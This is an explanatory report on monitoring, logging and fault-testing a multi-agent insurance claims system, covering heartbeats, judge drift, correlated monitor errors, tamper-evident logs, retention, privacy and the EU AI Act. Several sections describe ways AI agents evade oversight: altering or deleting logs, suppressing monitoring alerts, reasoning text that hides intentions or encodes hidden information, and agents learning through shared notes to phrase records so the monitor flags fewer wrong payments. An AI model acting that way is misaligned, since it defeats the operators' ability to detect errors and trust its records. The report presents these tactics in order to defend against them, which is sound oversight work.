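Each copy of an agent needs its own heartbeat. If one of the 20 document readers stops reporting, the hourly total of 417 claims falls by about 21, roughly as much as it normally varies at random from hour to hour. The program that waits for heartbeats also needs a list of every agent that should be reporting, preferably from the software that starts the agents. Without the list, it would not detect that a monitor had never been switched on. OpenAI has said that its monitor of agents' reasoning would probably have caught the Hugging Face attack if it had been running (Davies and Bearman, 2026, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*).

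### Comparing the records with outside counts

Heartbeats don't reveal partial losses. If the update stops only the reports of failed transfers, the heartbeats continue and the failure rate still incorrectly shows as zero. To detect the missing reports, the insurer has to compare its traces with records that someone else keeps.

A daily comparison for the claims system might look like this:

| Event | Outside record | Events listed outside | Spans stored | Listed but no span | Extra spans |
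|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model call | Provider's usage list | 400,000 | 392,400 | 8,000 | 400 |
| Policy lookup | Policy database's log | 10,000 | 10,000 | 12 | 12 |
| Payment | Bank statement | 9,200 | 9,198 | 3 | 1 |

The insurer should match individual identifiers rather than rely on totals. The totals for policy lookups agree exactly, even though 12 lookups left no span and another 12 were stored twice.

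The insurer groups the 8,000 missing model-call spans by agent and hour. Of these, 5,000 belong to one copy of the document reader, which stopped sending records at noon. The other 3,000 are spread across all the agents and are retries that the recording library merged into the span of the first attempt. The 400 extra spans come from a program that resent its records after a timeout.

The payments have the smallest gap and matter most. For two of the three unrecorded payments, the payer paid a claim a second time after the bank was slow to respond. An engineer made the third by running a script by hand. The one extra span records a transfer that the bank accepted, but the transfer isn't on the statement, so a customer is still waiting for the money.

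If the provider's bill gives only totals, the insurer can open a separate account key for each agent and compare the totals by key. If the insurer keeps only a sample of traces, it needs to count all calls before discarding any traces. The comparison still can't find calls that are missing from both records, such as those an agent makes through an account the insurer doesn't know about. Bills and statements also tend to arrive a day late, so the insurer still needs heartbeats for quick warnings.

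### Tests with known answers

Complete records are of little use if the monitor reads them badly. The insurer can test the monitor by sending the system invented claims. One of these might copy the leak claim, with a stand-in for the document reader that is built to pass on the quote's price. The monitor should flag that claim, and the alert should reach a person. The payer has to block the payment at the last moment, and the statistics have to exclude the claim, but the agents and the monitor shouldn't be able to tell that it is a test.

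Even if the monitor catches all 30 errors that the insurer plants in a month, its true miss rate could still be almost 10%, because 30 is a small sample. Drills before release use the same kind of planted error, but a monitor that passes them can break a month later, so the tests have to continue after release.

The people who review alerts need testing too. Reid and colleagues recommend putting known errors into the review queue and measuring how many the reviewers catch. They also suggest reviewing some old cases thoroughly without time pressure, then checking how many of the same errors reviewers catch under their usual workload. If reviewers catch 95% without time pressure but only 80% under their usual workload, they can recognise the errors but don't have enough time. The insurer should then hire more reviewers or slow the agents down.

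Suppose the insurer adds 12 planted errors a day to its queue of 239 alerts, which takes reviewers two extra hours. After 30 days, reviewers have caught 306 of the 360 planted errors, or 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 81–88%. The monitor flags 40 of the day's 50 wrong claims, so the monitor and reviewers together stop about 34. Without the test, the insurer would probably assume they stop 40.

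That estimate may be too high. The planted errors raise the share of alerts that are correct from 17% to 21%, which could make reviewers more attentive than usual. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted cases. The insurer should vary the errors and base some on real mistakes that reviewers once missed. It also has to plant errors among ordinary claims, because testing the queue doesn't show which errors the monitor fails to send there.

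### Has the judge changed, or have the agents?

Suppose an LLM judge gives the agents' work an average score of 0.92 in May and 0.88 in June. The agents may have got worse, or the provider may have updated the model behind the judge, so that the same work now gets a lower score.

To tell which, the insurer can keep a fixed set of old outputs that people have scored, and have the current judge rescore them regularly. Because these outputs don't change, if the judge's average on them also falls by 0.04, the judge has probably changed and the agents haven't. If the judge scores them as before, the cause is in the agents or the claims.

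Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, turns this into a running test. After every fifth new output, the judge rescores one item from the fixed set, and a program calculates the gap between its score and the human one. The program then places an imaginary bet that the gap has changed since the start. With the gap g on a scale from 0 to 1, its average at the start q and a stake λ, a bet that the judge has become harsher multiplies the program's money by

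e = 1 + λ(q − g)

The program chooses λ from earlier results only. If the judge hasn't changed, e averages 1, so the money has no tendency to grow. A theorem by Ville then implies that one unit of money has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 units, however often somebody checks. Li scores five qualities and bets in both directions on each, which makes ten bets. Sounding an alarm when any of them reaches 100 units keeps the total chance of a false alarm to at most 10%.

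If the judge becomes 0.10 harsher, g falls by 0.05. With λ = 1 and ignoring noise, the money then grows by about 5% per rescored item and reaches 100 units after about 95 items. With one item rescored for every five new outputs, the alarm would go off after about 475 outputs, or a little over an hour of the insurer's claims.

Li tested the method on two sets of human-scored texts, one of assistant replies and one of summaries. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, and the change came at item 300. In one test, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, which raised most scores by 0.02 to 0.07. With 200 fixed items, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on replies and 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 items, rescored a quarter as often, it detected the change in 4 of 60 runs on each set. Li calls this change a "silent version bump", but a real silent update might be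 smaller than a switch between two named models.

In a second test, stricter instructions lowered the judge's scores, which also made the agents appear to decline. The rule attributes the decline to the judge if the alarm on the fixed set comes before the main alarm or follows it within a set number of outputs. On replies, it wrongly attributed the decline to the system in 29 of 120 runs with a limit of 50 outputs, and in 10 with a limit of 300. On summaries, the wider limit produced no errors. Li reports that result as 240 correct out of 240, although the detailed counts cover only 120 such runs.

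Half of those runs also contained a real decline in the system. By design, the rule attributes the alarm to the judge in these cases, because a changed judge's scores are no longer good evidence about the agents. So an alarm about the judge doesn't rule out a problem with the agents. The insurer should have people or the previous judge score a sample of recent claims before it decides that nothing else is wrong.

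A standard significance test did much worse when Li ran it on the fixed set after every new score. It gave a false alarm in 75% of the streams of replies where nothing had changed, because a test with a 5% error rate has many chances to be wrong over hundreds of runs.

A fixed set can't reveal every problem, though. *PromptOps* (2026) uses "judge drift" for a different one, in which an unchanged judge agrees less with people because the cases have changed. If the insurer starts to cover solar panels, its judge might misread the new invoices while still scoring the whole fixed set correctly. The insurer would then blame the agents for the judge's errors. To avoid this, people need to score a fresh sample of cases every month or so, and some of those cases can go into a new fixed set.

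### Who monitors the monitors?

An LLM judge that checks agents must itself be checked, and so must whatever checks it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out this regress. Monitors built from language models share the weaknesses of the agents they watch, while monitors with fixed rules are more predictable but miss new kinds of failure. The paper suggests looking for designs in which monitors fail independently of agents, and lists this as an open challenge.

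Independence matters more than the number of checks. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of wrong claims. If their misses are independent, they both miss 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%. If the misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that gets past both is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.10 and ρ = 0.6, this is 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09, or 6.4%. One check alone misses five of the insurer's 50 wrong claims a day. Adding a second check reduces the number missed to one every two days if the checks' misses are independent, but only to about three a day if ρ = 0.6.

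The insurer can measure this by running both checks on the same planted errors. If each check misses 100 out of 1,000, about ten errors should get past both by chance. If 64 get past both, the second check adds little.

Language models tend to share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time among the 71 models on the first leaderboard, compared with 33% for random guesses. Among the 349 models on the second, the figure was 42%, compared with 13%. Reid and colleagues attribute the 60% to all of the more than 350 models in the study, but it comes only from the first leaderboard.

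The 60% measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, so it is also not the correlation in the formula above, which depends on how often they are wrong together. If judges can only pass or fail a claim, two judges that are both wrong must have given the same verdict. They therefore agree in 100% of such cases, even if their errors are independent.

The study is still a good reason for caution. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct. The effect was stronger for models from the same company as the grader. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so using better models as graders may not solve the problem.

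Voting doesn't necessarily help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The vote also gave weaker models the same weight as the best one, which probably accounts for some of the gap.

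The judge's input probably matters more than whether the insurer buys the judge from a different provider than its agents. If the judge and a fixed rule both use the document reader's record, both get $6,200 and a claim within the policy limit. A judge that uses the same model as the document reader but opens the invoice has a better chance of finding the mistake. The chain of monitors can end with a simple check that doesn't depend on the agents' records, such as looking at the bank statement or having a person read the original documents.

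### Records that nobody can quietly change

Reconstruction and monitoring both assume that the records haven't changed since the agents' programs wrote them. A careless administrator could delete some, or an agent with access to the log could alter them. Davies and Bearman cite an OpenAI report on misaligned agents, *Suppressing misalignment monitoring alerts and disabling misalignment monitoring*.

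Append-only storage accepts new entries but prevents changes to old ones or their deletion. It works best when the agents' programs can add entries, the investigators can read them, and the people who run the agents have no control over the storage. An agent that runs with an administrator's password could bypass these protections, so the agents' own permissions must also be set correctly.

A hash chain makes changes detectable even if someone gets past the permissions. The program computes a hash for each entry from its text and the hash of the entry before:

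hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

If someone changes entry 5,000, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. An auditor can find the change by recomputing the chain from the start.

Someone who controls the whole log could change an entry and recompute every later hash, or delete the last thousand entries, which leaves a shorter but valid chain. To make such tampering detectable, the insurer can send the latest hash and the number of entries to an outside auditor every hour. If anyone later rewrites those entries, the chain won't match the auditor's record. Changes within the current hour can still go unnoticed.

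A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the program wrote it. In the leak claim, it would preserve the document reader's entry that the repair cost $6,200. It also can't show that the program recorded everything that happened, so the insurer still needs to compare its records with the bank's.

### Is an agent's reasoning text good evidence?

Many models work through a problem in writing, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An investigator could read the document reader's chain of thought to learn why it chose the quote. A monitor could read it before payment and look for signs of a mistake or bad intent.

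Reid and colleagues consider a model's written reasoning one of the best tools available, because the model uses it as working notes and, for some tasks, has to write certain steps down. But the text can differ from what the model actually does. Davies and Bearman describe three ways this happens. The model may settle on an answer first and then write a justification. It may need the extra text to compute the answer, even though the words don't describe the computation. Or it may hide information in its choice of words.

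Each of the three has its own test, and no single test covers them all. Researchers can add a hint that changes the answer and check whether the text mentions it, alter the text and see whether the answer changes, or reword the text and see whether performance drops.

Even if a model's text is faithful, a monitor still has to be able to read it and recognise the problem. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a chain from the model's computation to its text, to the monitor and, for an agent, to its actions, and notes that each link has its own limits.

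Recent disclosures suggest that some of the most capable models are becoming harder to monitor through their written reasoning. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor this way than earlier models, could do many more tasks without writing any reasoning, and had more control over what it wrote. Google DeepMind called its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than past models, though its text was still readable. Anthropic's tests still find some unfaithful reasoning, but less in newer models. These results come mostly from the companies' own tests, which differ too much for a fair comparison.

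It makes sense for the insurer to treat the agents' written reasoning as evidence that needs checking. If the document reader writes "the quote is higher, so I will use that", an investigator has a strong lead to check against the documents. The absence of anything suspicious is only weak evidence that the payment is right. The text is probably least informative about simple steps, such as copying a price, which a model can do without writing any reasoning. Many customers also can't see the raw text, because developers worry that competitors will use it to train their own models.

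The insurer can measure whether the agents' reasoning text helps by running the monitor twice on the same planted errors, once with only the agents' actions and once with the reasoning text as well. Some of the planted cases should include a plausible but false justification, since the text can also mislead the monitor. The insurer should repeat the test whenever it changes models.

### Why monitor scores should stay out of training

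Training agents to avoid whatever the monitor flags can make its scores unreliable. An agent can lower its score either by behaving better or by making the same behaviour look better, and the training rewards both equally. Davies and Bearman warn that penalising particular content in the reasoning text can teach a model to hide its intentions without changing what it does. The monitor would then flag fewer problems, and operators couldn't tell from its scores whether the problems had gone away.

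Reid and colleagues therefore advise keeping the scores of safety monitors, and the content of messages between agents, out of any training signal. Most insurers don't train their own models, but agents can also adapt without training. If the document readers can see which claims the monitor flagged, one of them might write in the shared notes that claims pass more easily when the record says "final amount". The others would follow the note, and the monitor would flag fewer wrong payments. The scores should therefore also stay out of any file the agents can read.

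The insurer still has to act on the monitor's findings, which creates some of the same pressure. If engineers try 50 versions of a prompt and keep the one with the best score, they may select one that raises the judge's score without making more payments correct. It is safer to find the cause of a flagged error, fix it, and test the fix on claims scored by people and not used to choose it.

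## What limits what can be recorded and kept?

A few ordinary disks can hold full records of 10,000 claims a day for six months, so disk space is probably not the main limit for a system like the insurer's. But those records contain customers' bank details and photographs of their homes, and data protection law may limit how long the insurer can keep them. When agents belong to different organisations, the insurer can't read much of the evidence.

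### How much data does the claims system produce?

The agents make 40 model calls on each of 10,000 claims a day. If each call's span takes 50 kilobytes (KB) with its full input and output, the volume is

10,000 × 40 × 50 KB = 20 GB a day

Over 180 days this adds up to 3,600 GB, or 3.6 terabytes (TB). After that, the store stops growing if the insurer deletes the oldest day of data whenever it adds a new one.

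Each claim takes 2 megabytes (MB) of records. That is close to the median for the 50 failures that Raj and colleagues studied, which was 286,000 tokens, or a little over 1 MB at four characters per token. Records without text are far smaller. An event in Mishra and Sharad's test, which left out prompts and documents, took 588 bytes. At that size, 400,000 events a day take 235 MB, about 1% of the full records.

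At an illustrative price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing 3.6 TB costs $72 a month. A service that also makes the text searchable costs more. At 50 cents per gigabyte ingested, the insurer would pay $10 a day. Both amounts are small compared with the cost of model calls, since a document reader that costs 20 cents a claim alone costs $2,000 a day.

Long tasks can take much more storage to record, because an agent usually resends its whole history to the model at every call. If a coding agent makes 200 calls and each adds 8 KB to the history, storing every input in full takes 8 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) KB, or about 161 MB. Storing each new piece once, with a list of the pieces that went into each call, takes about 1.6 MB plus the lists.

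Storing ten photographs of 3 MB each per claim would add 300 GB a day to the claims system's records, 15 times the volume of the text. The insurer already keeps the photographs in its claim files, so each span can hold a reference and a hash instead of a copy. This works only if nobody deletes the claim file before the trace.

### Choosing which traces to keep

An operator that can't keep every record can keep a sample. In head sampling, the system decides whether to record a task when the task starts. This uses few resources because the agents never produce detailed records for the tasks left out, but at that point it is too early to tell which tasks will go wrong.

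Suppose the insurer keeps a random 1% of claims and a certain fault occurs 20 times a month. The chance of capturing it even once that month is

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%

To have a 95% chance of keeping at least one faulty trace, the insurer would have to keep the traces of about 14% of claims. Someone would still have to recognise a faulty trace among about 42,000.

All the agents also have to keep the same claims, because independent choices would leave almost no complete traces. If the trace identifier is random, they can make the same choice without exchanging messages. To keep 10% of claims, each agent's program reads the identifier as a number and keeps the claim if the number falls in the lowest tenth of the range. If the payer's records are especially valuable, its program can keep the lowest half, which includes every claim the others keep.

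In tail sampling, the system holds all of a task's spans until the task ends, then decides whether to keep them. It can keep the spans of every claim that failed, took too long or triggered a monitor, plus a random 1% of the rest. If each claim takes 55 seconds, the spans held at any moment add up to only about 13 MB. But if the insurer waits two days to learn whether the bank returned the money, the system has to hold the spans of 20,000 claims, or 40 GB, in a store that survives a restart.

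Tail sampling would probably have discarded the leak claim because it finished on time without an error. A rule that kept every claim with conflicting documents would have kept it, but an insurer that had thought of that rule could have used it to stop the payment. So the random share still matters for faults nobody expected, though it will miss most rare ones.

Tail sampling also distorts statistics. If 100 of a day's 10,000 claims fail, the insurer keeps all 100 and about 99 of the others, so about half the stored claims are failures. To get the true failure rate of 1%, an analyst has to count each of the other stored claims 100 times. For slow trends, it is better to calculate the metric from every claim before discarding any. If the share of claims paid from quotes rose from 0.3% to 0.9%, the number in a 1% sample would rise only from about two a week to about six. An exact daily count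 takes up almost no space and would reveal the rise much sooner.

### How long should records last?

Tiered retention keeps different records for different periods. The insurer might choose these:

| Records | Kept for | Space |
|---|---|---|
| Full text of every claim | 30 days | 600 GB |
| Full text of flagged claims and a random 1% of the rest | 400 days | About 270 GB |
| Spans without text, for every claim | 400 days | About 94 GB |
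| Daily metrics | 5 years | Under 1 GB |

The total is just under 1 TB, compared with 8 TB for 400 days of full text.

In the leak claim, an auditor noticed the payment after five weeks, five days after the insurer would have deleted the text under this plan. The remaining spans would show which agents acted and when, but not that the $6,200 came from a quote. Real incidents, such as the breaches by Anthropic's models, can take months to become public.

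The insurer can choose how long to keep full text by looking at how long its past errors took to surface. Suppose that half its wrong payments are found within 30 days, half of the remainder in the next 30, and so on. Keeping full text for 30 days would cover 50% of the errors that are eventually found, 90 days would cover 87.5%, and 180 days about 98%. These figures omit errors that nobody ever finds, and customers who are overpaid have little reason to report it.

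Some harm also shows up only across many decisions. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that screens and interviews job applicants and makes the final hiring decisions. Bias could be hard to identify from any one decision and become entrenched over time. They argue that logs may have to be kept long after the agent that produced them is gone, partly because a user can start another agent with the same inputs and memory. An investigator may then have to treat the two agents' logs as one.

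Stored memories need similar care. If a document reader follows a note that another copy of it wrote eight months ago, the record of who wrote the note should still exist. The insurer can keep that record while any agent can read the note, and start the 400-day retention period only when it deletes the note.

It also needs a way to suspend deletion. As soon as the auditor finds the leak claim, the insurer should preserve the records of every recent claim involving the same plumber's chain, before it knows which records matter.

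### Private data in the records

To show why the document reader chose $6,200, the insurer has to keep text from documents that include the customer's name and address. Tool calls can also contain passwords or trade secrets. Chan and colleagues note that agents' logs may count as personal data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. This could happen, for example, when an agent can read a folder of personal files.

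Private data also spreads from one agent to the next. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Mireshghallah and others in which models that summarised meetings between several people leaked private information about 40% of the time, even when explicitly told to protect it. An insurer therefore can't rely on a prompt to keep personal details out of handoffs or the logs that record them.

Data minimisation avoids some of the problem by giving each agent only what it needs. The payer needs an amount and an account, so its logs can't expose photographs it never received. But the assessor might need to see the invoice to catch a mistake by the document reader, and an insurer that hides the invoice for privacy removes that check.

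A redaction program removes private details before storage, but it will miss some names and remove some useful evidence. For example, if it replaced every number with the word "number", nobody could see that a quote and an invoice disagreed.

Reid and colleagues describe a more selective method, tokenisation, in which agents work with placeholders instead of real values. A separate program keeps the list of real values and inserts them only into fields that the recipient may see. If the agents never receive an account number, their logs can't contain it. If the program always uses the same placeholder for an account, an investigator can still see that two payments went to that account.

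Placeholders suit the payer better than the document reader, which reads raw documents. Something would have to find the private details in a scanned invoice before the reader saw it, and might miss a handwritten name. Placeholders can also hide near matches. "J. Smith" and "John Smith" would get different placeholders, so the assessor couldn't tell that they might be the same person.

The insurer can also encrypt the text and leave the rest of each span readable. Engineers can then follow a claim from agent to agent, count retries and chart response times without opening any documents. Someone outside the engineering team holds the keys and releases one when an investigation needs it. But nobody can search encrypted text for unexpected patterns, so the insurer should calculate useful fields before encrypting the text, such as whether each amount came from a quote or an invoice.

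The readable part can still reveal a lot. If the insurer had an agent for suspected fraud, anyone who saw its name in a trace would know that the customer was under suspicion.

Encryption also helps when privacy conflicts with secure logging. An append-only log prevents deletion, but a customer may have a right to have their data deleted. If the insurer encrypts each claim with its own key and builds the hash chain from the encrypted text, it can destroy one key and make that claim unreadable without breaking the chain. It must also destroy every backup of the key and any unencrypted copies of the text.

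For records that remain, Chan and colleagues suggest limiting both the detail and the number of records each person can see. The detail can range from summary statistics to records without names to identifiable records. A person might have access to all records, only to approved searches, or only to single records requested with a good reason. At the insurer, the operations room could see totals, engineers could search traces without names, and an investigator could request the full record of one claim. Such limits slow some investigations, as they did when Anthropic's engineers tried to reproduce the 2025 bugs.

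A monitor can also check activity without storing it. Chan and colleagues compare this to a messaging app that deletes harmful messages on arrival but keeps no chat history. They report that some cloud providers offer business customers model access on these terms, and that Google's version kept logs for 72 hours. This protects confidential text, but a monitor can only stop problems it detects at the time, and if someone discovers a different problem a week later, there are no records to reconstruct it from.

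### What does EU law require?

The EU's AI Act requires logs only from high-risk systems. These include the uses listed in its Annex III and certain products, or safety components of products, covered by the EU laws listed in its Annex I. A legal note on the Act, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, mentions systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or insurance prices. The claims system instead pays for home repairs, so the Act may not require logs from it. An insurer that used similar agents to price life insurance would probably need to keep logs.

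According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks or substantial changes to the system, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to monitoring by the organisation that uses the system.

The Article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database. Those logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the Article doesn't mention prompts, handoffs or intermediate results. A company could plausibly comply and still be unable to find an error like the one in the leak claim.

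Article 19 covers providers, which develop a system or have it developed and put it on the market under their own name. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers must keep the automatically generated logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other laws, particularly those on personal data, can change that period. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep the logs as part of the documentation those rules require.

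Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use a system. The European Commission's *Article 26* summary also says logs must be kept for at least six months, and the article's text again limits the duty to logs under the deployer's control. An insurer that built its own high-risk system could have both the provider's and the deployer's duties. If it used a hosted model, it would have to keep its own records of the calls, but it couldn't keep logs that only the model's provider holds.

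Six months is 181 to 184 days, so a program that deletes logs after 180 days would break the rule. The insurer's plan to keep full text for only 30 days might be lawful, because the spans without text are kept for 400 days. That depends on whether those spans cover the events in Article 12, which is a question for a lawyer.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union amended the Act that year and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. According to the amending regulation, the reason was delays in standards, guidance and the creation of national authorities.

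A system can stay on the market without meeting the new requirements if its provider lawfully placed the first unit of that type and model on the market before the relevant date and doesn't significantly change the design. This exemption may be hard to keep for agent systems, because their operators often replace the model or add tools. The amendments also let the European Commission limit some duties, including those on logs, for Annex I products where product law already gives equivalent protection. EU data protection law still applies, so the Act doesn't justify keeping every customer's documents indefinitely.

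### When agents belong to different organisations

Reid and colleagues divide multi-agent systems into three tiers by the rules that the interacting agents have in common. The tiers also affect what an investigator can see:

| Tier | Who governs the agents | What an investigator can see |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs all of them | Every agent's records, if the organisation kept them |
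| Federated governance | Several organisations, under shared rules | Its own records and those the others agree to share |
| Open environments | No common authority | Its own records, including messages it received |

An organisation can change tier without noticing. The four claims agents are under singular governance, but if a customer uses a personal agent to submit a claim, the system gains an agent that the insurer doesn't govern. Reid and colleagues warn that systems built for human customers may be in the wrong tier for this reason.

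Suppose the plumber's chain also has an agent, and the document reader asks it for the price of the kitchen repair. The chain's agent replies "$6,200". The insurer's trace contains the question and the answer, but it doesn't show whether the chain's agent looked up the quote by mistake, misunderstood the question or had instructions to give the higher figure.

If the two companies had an agreement, they could join their records. Reid and colleagues recommend shared identities that link each agent to a responsible organisation, a shared log that makes tampering evident, and records that each participant signs. A company signs a record by using a secret key to add a code that others can check without the key. The signature proves that the plumber's chain committed itself to its record, but not that the record is true. If the two companies' signed records disagree, at least one is wrong. If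 the plumber's agent also signs each message, the insurer can prove what it received.

Joining records still doesn't reveal patterns that no single participant can see. A fraudster might send the same invoice to three insurers, each of which would see one normal claim. Reid and colleagues call this a population-scale monitoring gap and propose shared monitoring that combines data from all participants. Participants can sometimes share patterns instead of customer data. Reid and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Swift, the network that carries messages between banks, in which 13 banks improved fraud detection this way.

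Such agreements must make sharing compulsory where some participants benefit from secrecy. If sellers' pricing agents settle on high prices together, the sellers gain and have little reason to volunteer the evidence. Sharing also faces technical obstacles, because agent vendors may adopt different identity standards, and no institution has clearly taken on the job of connecting them.

In open environments, an organisation often can't tell who runs the other agent, or whether it is dealing with an agent. It can still keep good records of its own side of the interaction, verify what it receives and restrict what its agents can do. Voluntary identity registries may help, but Reid and colleagues describe this infrastructure as largely immature.

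Dey and Viradecha (2026), in *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web*, audited Agentverse, a platform that hosts agents and has a public registry of more than 36,000. In early 2026, developers could fetch an agent's recent logs only by requesting them repeatedly. The platform had no log search and kept only a rolling window of recent logs, so developers who wanted older records had to copy them elsewhere before they disappeared. The platform was changing quickly, so some of this may be out of date.

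### Visibility and surveillance

Chan and colleagues earlier proposed seeing across these boundaries by combining real-time monitoring and activity logs with agent identifiers, which show other parties that they are dealing with an agent and, if necessary, which one. An identifier can point to an "agent card" with details such as the agent's user, developer and permissions. If victims reported an agent for financial scams, a regulator could match the identifier on the transactions to the card and ask the company running the agent to investigate or shut it down.

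Visibility measures are hardest to apply to agents that people run on their own or rented computers. Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could look for very large deployments and ask for proof that the user has visibility measures in place. Banks and other online services could refuse requests from agents without identifiers. An agent might get around this by using a website as a person would, but many developers would probably prefer the official interface because it is easier.

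The main objections to recording agents' activity concern privacy and abuse of power. As agents take over more of people's activities, a record of what an agent did becomes a record of its user's life. Agents are also easier to watch than people, because so much of their activity passes through a few companies. A government or company could abuse that access, and monitoring the customers of the few large cloud providers would amount to monitoring much of society.

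They also worry about concentrated power. If important services accepted only agents from certified companies, users would have to accept those companies' terms, including excessive logging. Someone who needed an agent that worked in a less common language might find that no certified company offered one.

Chan and colleagues propose starting with voluntary standards and free tools for adding identifiers. They also suggest requiring identifiers only for high-risk services, such as laboratories that handle pathogens, and prioritizing business use over personal use. They don't call for immediate adoption. A year later, *Governing AI Agents* (2025) still described visibility into agents as limited.

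Identifiers have since come into use in payments. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard launched a service in Australia in January 2026 that lets cardholders authorise an agent to buy things for them. The merchant and the banks on both sides can recognise that an agent made the purchase. Payments seem a reasonable place to start, since banks already record who pays whom and the identifier adds little to what they know about the customer. A cloud company that inspected everything its customers' agents did would learn far more and would need a much stronger justification.

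## What should be tested before launch?

Before launch, the team should deliberately break the whole system in a sandbox, a closed copy that can't affect real customers. The team should check that an alarm goes off in time and reaches a person, and that someone outside the team can work out what happened. Official bodies recommend such tests, but little of their guidance is binding, and they mostly let the operator decide what counts as a pass.

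### What official bodies ask for

The most cautious advice is in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), which calls rigorous monitoring and human oversight "essential prerequisites" and recommends agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The guidance comes from six cybersecurity agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, and was announced on 1 May (CISA, 2026). Taken literally, this advice would probably rule out the insurer's payer, which sends thousands of dollars without a person's approval. The document reader and the assessor could still prepare claims for people to approve.

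In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the Singapore government agency IMDA recommends testing whether agents complete tasks accurately, follow policy, call the right tools in the right order and cope with errors. It also recommends testing the agents both separately and together, and repeating the tests with small changes to the inputs. The country's digital ministry, MDDI, presented the framework as guidance in January in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The current version dates from May and incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies.

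Reid and colleagues give the most specific list of faults to inject: unavailable sub-agents, corrupted outputs, delayed responses, contradictory tool results, malformed messages and degraded outside services. They cite a playbook from NIST, the US standards institute, and refer to an earlier report, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), for detailed advice on making tests gradually more realistic. They also note that AIUC-1, a voluntary standard for AI agents, requires logs of the full chain of execution.

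Binding rules are easier to find in medicine. Mirto and colleagues explain that the EU's Medical Devices Regulation requires manufacturers to monitor their devices after sale and keep documentation, though the official guidance on applying those duties isn't binding. Neither covers a home insurer, and the EU AI Act's logging duties don't apply yet.

| Source | Force | Specific demands | General demands |
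|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners | Advice | Agents can't write to logs; a person approves any request to delete them | Monitor all agent operations; deploy in phases |
| IMDA | Advice | Test agents separately and together; define which changes trigger a review | Test in realistic conditions |
| Reid and colleagues | Advice to industry and government | Inject faults at handoffs and tools; have reviewers reconstruct finished tasks | Evaluate the whole system |
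| AIUC-1 | Binds only firms that adopt it | Log the full chain of execution | – |
| EU Medical Devices Regulation | Law for device makers | – | Monitor after sale; keep documentation |

### A launch drill for the claims system

Agents that pass their own tests can still fail together, so the sandbox should contain all four agents, the 20 copies of the document reader, their shared notes, the monitoring and the alerts. Stand-ins replace the bank and other outside services. Reid and colleagues suggest starting with few agents and a narrow range of actions. Once the full system runs at its normal load of about 417 claims an hour, the drill could work like this:

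1. The team runs the system for several hours without faults and counts the false alarms.
2. Someone who won't be on call chooses a fault and a random start time. Some runs contain no fault, so the people on call can't assume that something is wrong.
3. The fault begins. The clock stops when an alert reaches the engineer on call or the time limit runs out.
4. Someone outside the team receives the stored records and tries to explain what happened.
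5. The team restores the system and repeats the drill with a different claim or agent.

The team will probably have to build its own tools for injecting faults. Huo and colleagues report that agent frameworks rarely let developers do this. They cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7–8% of tests covered security, performance, resilience or similar requirements. A small program between the agents can inject many of the faults by delaying, changing or dropping messages.

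These pass criteria would suit the claims system:

| Fault | How the team causes it | Expected signal | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed tool | The policy database answers six minutes late on every claim | Burn-rate alert for late claims | Page within 20 minutes; no approval without a policy lookup |
| Corrupted handoff | A program changes $2,600 to $6,200 on the way to the assessor | The record received differs from the record sent | Payer holds the claim in 30 of 30 trials |
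| Orphaned sub-agent | The team shuts down the assessor but not the helper it started | The helper's heartbeats continue after the assessor's stop | Alert within 5 minutes; helper stops within 10 |
| Slow latency rise | The team adds 0.5% a day to the response times in 30 days of test records | CUSUM alarm for the document reader | Ticket by day 21 |
| Stopped log stream | The team cuts off the payer's records while it keeps working | Missed heartbeats and a gap in the chart | Alert within 5 minutes; the bank's list reveals every unrecorded payment |
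| Wrong document | A stand-in for the document reader passes on the quote's price | The monitor finds that the record and the invoice disagree | Payer holds at least 72 of 100 claims |

The time limits follow from how the alarms work. When every claim is late, the burn-rate alert needs about 14 minutes, so the 20-minute limit leaves some margin. The CUSUM would go off on day 15 without noise, so the day-21 limit allows for ordinary variation. The team doesn't have to wait three weeks to test this, because a program can feed the alarm a month of altered records in minutes. This doesn't test the recording, so the team should also slow the live document reader by a second and check that its spans show the delay.

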